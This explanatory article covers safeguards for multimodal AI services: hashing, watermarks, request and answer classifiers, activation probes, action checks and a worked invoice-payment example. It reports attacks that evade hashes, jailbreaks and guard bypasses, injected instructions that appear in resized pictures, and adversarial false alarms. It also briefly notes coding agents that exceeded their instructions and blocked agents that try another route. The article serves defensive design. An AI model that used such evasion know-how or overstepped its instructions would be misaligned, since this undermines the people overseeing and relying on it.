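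PDQ reduces a picture to 64 × 64 brightness values, applies a cosine transform like JPEG's, and keeps 256 bits that describe the broad pattern of light and dark. JPEG mostly discards finer detail, so recompression changes few of these bits. If h(x) is the hash of an upload and h(r) that of a reference image, the system reports a match when

d(h(x), h(r)) ≤ t,

where d counts the bits that differ and t is the permitted number. A related video system, vPDQ, accepts up to 31 differing bits per frame. Newer systems use neural networks to compute the hash, which can help with changes such as cropping.

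Raising t catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated images. The risk grows with the number of references, because the system compares each upload with all of them. If a single comparison with an unrelated image produces a false match with probability p, a list of N references produces an average of

N × p

false matches per harmless upload. With 100,000 references and p = 10⁻⁷, this is 0.01, or about 10,000 false matches per million uploads. With 10 million references, it is one per upload. A false match with illegal material can lead to an accusation against an innocent user, so an operator may have to set a strict threshold and miss heavily altered copies.

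In October 2026, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni published an open benchmark of this trade-off in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. They compared 21 image fingerprints (perceptual hashes and longer descriptions produced by neural networks) on 98,985 product photos. The tests included copies that had been compressed, resized, cropped, rotated or captioned.

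The best fingerprint found 75.5% of altered copies at a false-match probability of 10⁻⁷ per comparison, but its training data was restricted to non-commercial use. DINOv2, the best with a permissive licence, found 65.0%. These averages include severe changes, such as crops that keep only 30% of each side, so they understate how well the methods cope with ordinary recompression. Most false matches were near-copies in the product catalogue, which might be rarer in a more varied collection. The benchmark excluded PhotoDNA, which is licensed only for child-safety work, so the results do not measure how often deployed systems miss illegal images.

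### Making hashes harder to evade

Attackers can still evade a hash that tolerates compression. In August 2026, Sun, Kim and colleagues tested eight neural-network hashes in *Double Down on Defense*. In an average of 98.6% of cases, attackers with full knowledge of a hash could change a picture so that it no longer matched. Attackers without access to the hash's internal values succeeded in 20.6% of cases.

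Sun and colleagues propose DualShield, a defence with two parts. The first, smoothing, adds random noise to both an uploaded picture and the reference, compares them many times and takes a majority vote. The second, hardening, slightly alters a picture before its owner publishes it, so that later copies lie further from the matching threshold.

| Defence | Success with full knowledge | Success without internal access |
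|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Smoothing | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% |

Hardening provides much of the benefit, but it cannot protect a list of known illegal images because attackers can start from copies of the originals that already circulate. That leaves smoothing, which on its own barely reduced the success of attackers without internal access.

The stronger defence also made some hashes worse at recognising copies altered by ordinary operations. SSCD missed 23.6% of these copies, up from 0.5%, mainly because of cropping and rotation. Another hash, C-PDQ, resisted every attack but also matched every pair of unrelated images, with or without the defence. Excluding C-PDQ raises the attacks' average success rate against the full defence from 11.8% to 13.5%.

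### Watermarks

Watermarking hides a signal in a picture or recording before its release, and a decoder can later read that signal without searching a list of references. It works only if whoever made the file cooperates, so it cannot identify pictures from a generator that adds no mark. European Union law requires providers of AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Since 2 December 2026, this duty has also covered systems already on the market before August 2026.

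A watermark usually contains a key of n bits, and compression can flip some of them. The checker can still accept a picture if at least k bits agree with the expected key. For an unmarked picture whose decoded bits are random, the probability of a false match is

P = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits from n. With 256 bits, agreement on about 65% of them is enough to keep this probability below one in a million. With 16 bits, even a perfect match happens by chance about once in 65,536 attempts, so a short key provides weaker evidence.

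Kazempourradi and colleagues tested watermarks on 85 images. PixelSeal, the best watermark overall, retained 98.8% of its bits at the recommended strength after JPEG compression at quality 75. Every image passed the test against its expected key, but only 31.8% had all 256 bits correct. A checker that has to read an unknown key would therefore need a stronger mark or an error-correcting code.

TrustMark has such a code and recovered the full key from every picture at its default strength, but its detector reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore recommend checking for the expected key instead of accepting any valid one. Cropping damaged the watermarks more than compression did. When a crop kept half the width and half the height, TrustMark and another method, Video Seal, recovered no more bits than guessing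 would.

Using a watermark and a fingerprint together can recover more copies, because they fail on different ones. In a test on the same pictures, the two together identified 69% of altered image copies. But adding a watermark changes the picture, which moved one standardized hash, the ISCC code, past its matching threshold for 62.0% of images. A service that uses both should therefore test whether its fingerprints still match after marking, and may need to store the fingerprint of the marked version.

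Even the decoding software can affect the result. In the benchmark, computers with different processor types converted the same file's colours slightly differently, which flipped some watermark bits.

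## Where to put the check in a multimodal pipeline

A detector of AI-generated pictures works best on the file as it arrives, before the service's own compression removes more traces of how the picture was made. A check for hidden instructions has to examine the picture after resizing, because the model receives that version, so no single position suits both checks. The table compares six points where a service can place a check, from the uploaded file to the action an assistant is about to take.

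| Position | Catches | Misses | Added delay and computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw file | Evidence that later steps destroy, such as file structure, hidden layers and generator traces | Content that appears only after decoding, resizing or transcription | Very little for a hash or a file header, more for a neural detector |
| Canonicalized file | Mismatches between equivalent encodings of the same content | Content that a later lossy step reveals | One decoding, which the service needs anyway, and one classifier |
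| Exact model input | Mismatches between check and model | Mismatches with what a person sees, evidence already lost, content the check can't read | One classifier |
| Model's activations | Mismatches between check and model, and some content that a separate guard can't read | Evidence the model never received, content the model misreads | Almost none |
| Output | Harmful answers, whatever form the request took | Harm in the upload itself, answers in disguised wording | One classifier, plus a wait for enough of the answer |
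| Requested action | Harmful actions, whatever input caused them | Harmful answers in words, harm spread over many ordinary actions | One check per action, or a pause for a person to decide |

Only a check on the file or a processed copy of it can protect people who will view the upload themselves. Checking an assistant's answers does not help if a platform publishes a photo whose HDR rendition contains explicit content. A check on the assistant's actions works the same way whether an instruction came from a resized picture, a garbled recording or a web page, so it can limit the damage from mismatches that nobody has discovered yet.

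Developers can already buy or download checks for several of these positions. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's software kit for agents, which has separate checks for inputs, outputs and tool calls and can request human approval.

### Checking the request or the answer

A check on the request can block it before the model starts computing an answer, but it has to predict what that answer would contain. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 2 on jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Given only the prompt, it detected 71.6% of the jailbreaks from one automated method. A check on the answer has more evidence to use, but the service has to generate the answer first.

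Cai and colleagues propose a compromise in which very small language models, with 125 million to 1 billion parameters, write several draft answers, and the guard judges the prompt together with the drafts. This works because a jailbreak written for a large model often affects small ones too. On average, the guard missed 32.4% fewer jailbreaks than when it judged the prompt alone, and 17.4% fewer than when it judged the real answer. The benefit varied greatly, and each average was smaller than its standard deviation. Waiting for a 70-billion-parameter model's answer took over 30 times as long, while harmless prompts took only 0.59% longer than before. The draft models accept only text, so a service would have to transcribe pictures and recordings first.

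Guards differ widely in speed. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured latencies of less than 0.1 seconds for small classifiers, up to 3.7 seconds for guard models, and 7.88 seconds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning.

The most detailed published figures on checks around a deployed model come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., January 2025), which describes one classifier for requests and another for answers. Together they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

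The answer classifier received the answer without the question, so it could miss answers that are harmful only in light of the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request while the model is still writing. To save compute, the paper then used a cascade, in which a lighter check examines all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a better one. In the final version, the lighter check reads the model's activations.

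Paid testers tried to obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it worked on more than five of the questions.

| System | Computation, older design = 100 | Serious attacks found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
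| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with activation probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the evidence on security is weaker. The counts are so small that chance could explain the difference between any two of these systems, and the testers' questions and payments changed between rounds. Outside the paid programme, experts with automated tools found attacks on the two-classifier cascade that worked across all the questions.

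The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but those figures come from different samples. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries.

### Reading the model's activations

A probe calculates a score from numbers that the model produces anyway. For each token t, a linear probe computes

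z(t) = w · h(t) + b,

where h(t) is the list of activations at that token, and w and b are weights learned from labelled examples. A high z(t) indicates harm. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that one odd token does not condemn a whole answer. If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 10, the average is −1.25, still on the harmless side. In use, a running average does the same job with less memory.

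Training labels also apply to a whole exchange, but harmful exchanges usually begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the tokens where the probe gives its highest harm scores, so there is little penalty for scoring a harmless opening as harmless.

By their estimate, a probe on all layers of the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combined the two scores:

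final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the combination of probe and classifier worked better than either part alone, and better than two separate classifiers. The probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's, probably because the probe uses different evidence. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

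Google has also deployed probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks and found that they worked less well on long prompts. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens, of which 20 neighbouring ones score 3 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.96, so a probe that averages all the scores doesn't flag the prompt. The highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens is 3. Probes that use such local maxima worked better on long prompts, even though they had been trained only on short ones.

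Their best probes matched classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that used the probe's score when it was very high or very low, and sent the remaining cases to Flash, made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide. The improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the probe, and the tests covered only requests, not answers.

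Probes are attractive for pictures and sound because they read the model's activations after the input has been resized, merged or pruned. A probe placed before a pruning step loses this advantage. These two sets of tests used written requests, though, and probes trained on text may not work on other inputs. When Song and colleagues applied text-trained probes to low-resolution pictures, the probes recognized harmful requests only in the deeper layers, so a probe on a single middle layer might miss them. Developers who use a model through a company's API usually can't read its activations.

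A model can also judge a conversation in words after answering. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, a short added instruction prompts the model to return a verdict and a priority for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

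Those rates suit monitoring better than automatic blocking. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. The check also uses the same version of the input that the model answered from, so it can't flag words in a picture that the model failed to read.

### Checking the action

An assistant that can delete files or send money needs a check between its decision and the action. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules such a check can enforce if it has to decide before an irreversible action. The check can enforce "Never transfer more than €500 a day to one person" by adding up past transfers and blocking any that would exceed the limit. It can't enforce "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because nobody knows at the time of payment whether a confirmation will follow.

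Many rules also depend on a judgement, such as whether an email contains private information, which makes errors unavoidable. Ray adds that a blocked agent may try something else. So error rates measured on recorded actions may not hold once the check is switched on.

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, has an automatic check of this kind called auto mode. gu-log (2026) summarizes the figures from its launch in March. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and a second stage that reviewed the actions it flagged reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some bad actions, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 cases in which the assistant had exceeded its instructions.

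The alternative is to ask the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. The company paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers did worse as the session went on, catching about 17% early and 5% after 50 or more requests. The gap between testers and auto mode is very large, though people may be more careful with their own files than the testers were in a test environment.

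Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich gave the assistant routine maintenance tasks with instructions of varying precision. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81.0%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). The assistant used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is older than the models in Anthropic's August tests. The tasks also differed, and a clearly dangerous command is much easier to recognize than an ordinary deletion that goes slightly beyond what the user wanted.

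Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models with auto mode on. With the safeguards off, the average success rate was only 0.09%. The models' own resistance therefore accounts for nearly all of that result, and the test provides little evidence of how much the action check adds.

### Cheap filters and full pipelines

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models have no reliable prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. An attacker can easily produce prompts that lead such a model to harmful output but that no fast filter can distinguish from harmless prompts. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. A related theorem describes situations in which even a filter slower than the model can't recognize harmful outputs.

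The theorem shows only that such models exist, and the model in the proof is artificial. But *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze et al., 2025) showed that the same imbalance in computing power makes real systems vulnerable, including four commercial chat services and 14 open guard models.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, by Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), is more encouraging. Most earlier studies attacked a model alone, but this one put filters before and after it. It tested ten published jailbreak methods on seven models with six filters, and concluded that nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter.

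That conclusion needs a closer look, because one of the six filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless prompt. If one filter flags everything, "at least one" filter will flag any prompt, harmful or not. The table shows how each filter handled 417 harmless prompts on sensitive topics, such as the history of bomb technology, and how long it took.

| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged, without a jailbreak | Seconds per sample |
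|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 5% | 77% | 0.455 |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 96% | 0.028 |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 47% | 0.030 |
| GradSafe | 12% | 97% | 40.67 |
| OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model | 14% | 99% | 7.22 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.219 |

The conclusion largely holds without PromptGuard, because o3 usually let through fewer than 10% of the jailbreak prompts. Other filters missed many prompts. For one method aimed at the open model Vicuna, OpenAI's moderation service let through 81% of the prompts and Llama Guard let through 45%, while o3 caught nearly all of them. That method rarely succeeded against Vicuna even without a filter.

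The theorem and the experiment are compatible because they cover different attackers and filters. Xin and colleagues took a fixed list of known attacks, most of them not designed to evade a filter, and looked for a filter that caught each one. In the theorem, the attacker can prepare for any fast filter. The theorem also covers only filters that use much less compute than the model, whereas o3 is far more capable than most of the models it guarded in these tests and takes far more compute to run. A service can therefore block most copied jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to someone who studies its filter.

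A guard may also achieve a high detection rate on known attacks by relying on the wrong evidence. Zhang and colleagues, who tested guards on encoded requests, point out that a guard can block an attack by interpreting its content or by reacting to its unusual format. The detection rate is the same either way, but a guard that relies on format may fail when the format changes.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. Their theorem does not rule out probes, which use the model's own computation instead of trying to repeat it with less compute. That is a reason to include a probe, but the adaptive tests on Gemini show that probes aren't necessarily secure.

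### The price of another check

If a service blocks an input whenever any check flags it, false positives add up. For k independent checks that each flag a share f of harmless inputs, the total is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

Four independent checks that each flag 1% of harmless inputs together flag 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% of them, or about 39,000 in a million. To keep the total at 1%, each check could flag only about 0.25%. If the four 1% checks wrongly flag the same inputs, the total can be as low as 1%, but they probably also miss the same attacks.

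Requiring two of the four checks to agree would reduce false positives to about 0.06%. This rule is reasonable for four classifiers that examine the same view, but it defeats the purpose of checking different views, because an instruction that appears only in the shrunken picture will trigger only the check on that picture.

Ray's analysis helps to decide which checks are worth adding. The information available to a set of checks determines the best possible trade-off between missed harm and false alarms, and only adding a check with access to new information can improve on it. Real classifiers fall short of this trade-off, so a second one on the same view of the input may still help, but a check on a different view or on the model's activations offers more room for improvement.

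Attackers can also cause false alarms. In the 2026 study *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, slightly altered harmless pictures made four multimodal guards raise false alarms in 78% to 84% of cases, regardless of the accompanying text. The person who uploads such a picture may have found it online and not know it was altered. An attacker could use this to make a competitor's service reject ordinary customers, who might then demand weaker filters. The attack required full access to the guard, which anyone has if the guard is an open model. Saving the picture as a JPEG barely helps, as the earlier compression results showed.

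The damage from a false alarm depends on what the service does next. Claude Fable 5 passes flagged biology questions to a less capable model instead of refusing them. An update in August 2026 reduced these switches by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). For cybersecurity, the company has accepted more false positives. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, it chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, and its classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses.

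### Six design rules

Using one decoder for the check, the model and the display removes mismatches caused by different libraries, colour conversions or text normalization. This works only if the service controls all three, and a hosted model may resize the picture again. Any bug in the decoder also affects all three. For example, if it ignores an HDR gain map, neither the check nor the preview will show the second rendition.

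Checks for prompt injection and checks on requests to the model belong after the last lossy step, but synthetic-media detectors and PDF scanners belong before processing, because it removes evidence they need. A service with both concerns needs checks in both places.

An approval should also expire when the input changes. An assistant may crop a screenshot, load another part of a video, or fetch a web page after the first check. Schwarz warns that stored content can re-enter a conversation without a new check, and recommends checks whenever content passes into a plan, a tool call or the system's memory. Claude Code already does part of this with a probe that scans web pages, files and tool results, and adds a warning to the model's context if it finds a likely injection. A service can make approvals of its own inputs expire by storing a cryptographic hash of the checked version with the verdict,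 and refusing any version whose hash differs.

Comparing the raw and processed views of an input reveals differences that checking only one view would miss. The examples so far, including ScaleGuard for resized pictures, had low false-positive rates in small or specialized tests. But the two views often differ for legitimate reasons, and the comparison can't find harm that is present in both. The comparison makes the most sense where a mismatch could lead to an action, such as a payment to an account number read from a picture.

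Showing users a preview of what the model receives is a useful addition to an automatic check but a poor substitute for one. A preview adds almost no overhead and can reveal text that appears during resizing. However, it does not reveal adversarial perturbations, and the permission tests suggest that few people will study it carefully.

The same evidence is a reason to ask users about sensitive actions only rarely. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the assistant presents for approval. This shows that people don't approve everything out of habit, but it doesn't prove that fewer questions lead to better decisions, because plans and commands differ. A good confirmation names the recipient, the amount or the files, taken directly from the requested action instead of from the model's summary.

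### A voice note, a screenshot and typed text

Suppose someone sends an assistant a screenshot of an invoice, a voice note asking it to pay before Friday, and a typed message saying "use the household account". The service prepares each input once, then passes it to the assistant's main model, which takes in sound, pictures and text directly.

| Input | Version for the model | Additional versions for checks |
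|---|---|---|
| Voice note | Decoded sound at the model's sampling rate | A transcript |
| Screenshot | Picture flattened and resized to the model's limits | The raw file, OCR text and a 64 × 64 pixel copy |
| Typed text | Text without dangerous invisible characters | A simplified copy with encoded passages decoded |

The service stores a single hash of the three model versions. A multimodal guard then examines the three versions together, because a harmless picture and a harmless sentence can combine into a harmful request. Text filters check the transcript, the OCR text and the typed words, each labeled with its source. The label matters because "transfer the money now" is an ordinary request when the user types it but suspicious in small print on an invoice.

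These checks can run at the same time. At the speeds given earlier, AudioGuard, OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard would take about 1.9 seconds one after another and 1.4 seconds in parallel, though these are rough figures because the measurements come from different hardware. The model can start working during this time if the service holds back the model's answer and any action until the checks finish. A probe monitors the model's activations throughout, and an exchange classifier checks the answer as the model generates it.

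The model now outputs a request to transfer €480 to the account number on the invoice. A fixed rule checks the account against the user's saved payees and the amount against a daily limit. The payee is new, so the service shows the account number, the amount and the part of the resized screenshot that contains them, and asks for confirmation.

If shrinking the screenshot had revealed an instruction to pay someone else, the guard could have caught it in the resized picture. If the guard had missed it, the payment rule would still have stopped the transfer because the payee was unfamiliar. If a perturbation had garbled the voice note's transcript, the text filter would have found nothing, but the probe, the answer check and the payment rule don't depend on the transcript. A false invoice with a plausible name and the same account number in every version would pass all the content checks, and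 only the user could tell that no such bill was due.

The screenshot might also trigger a false alarm. The service could then set the picture aside and ask the user to type the account number and amount. Typing them takes half a minute, and the payment still has to pass the same rule and confirmation.
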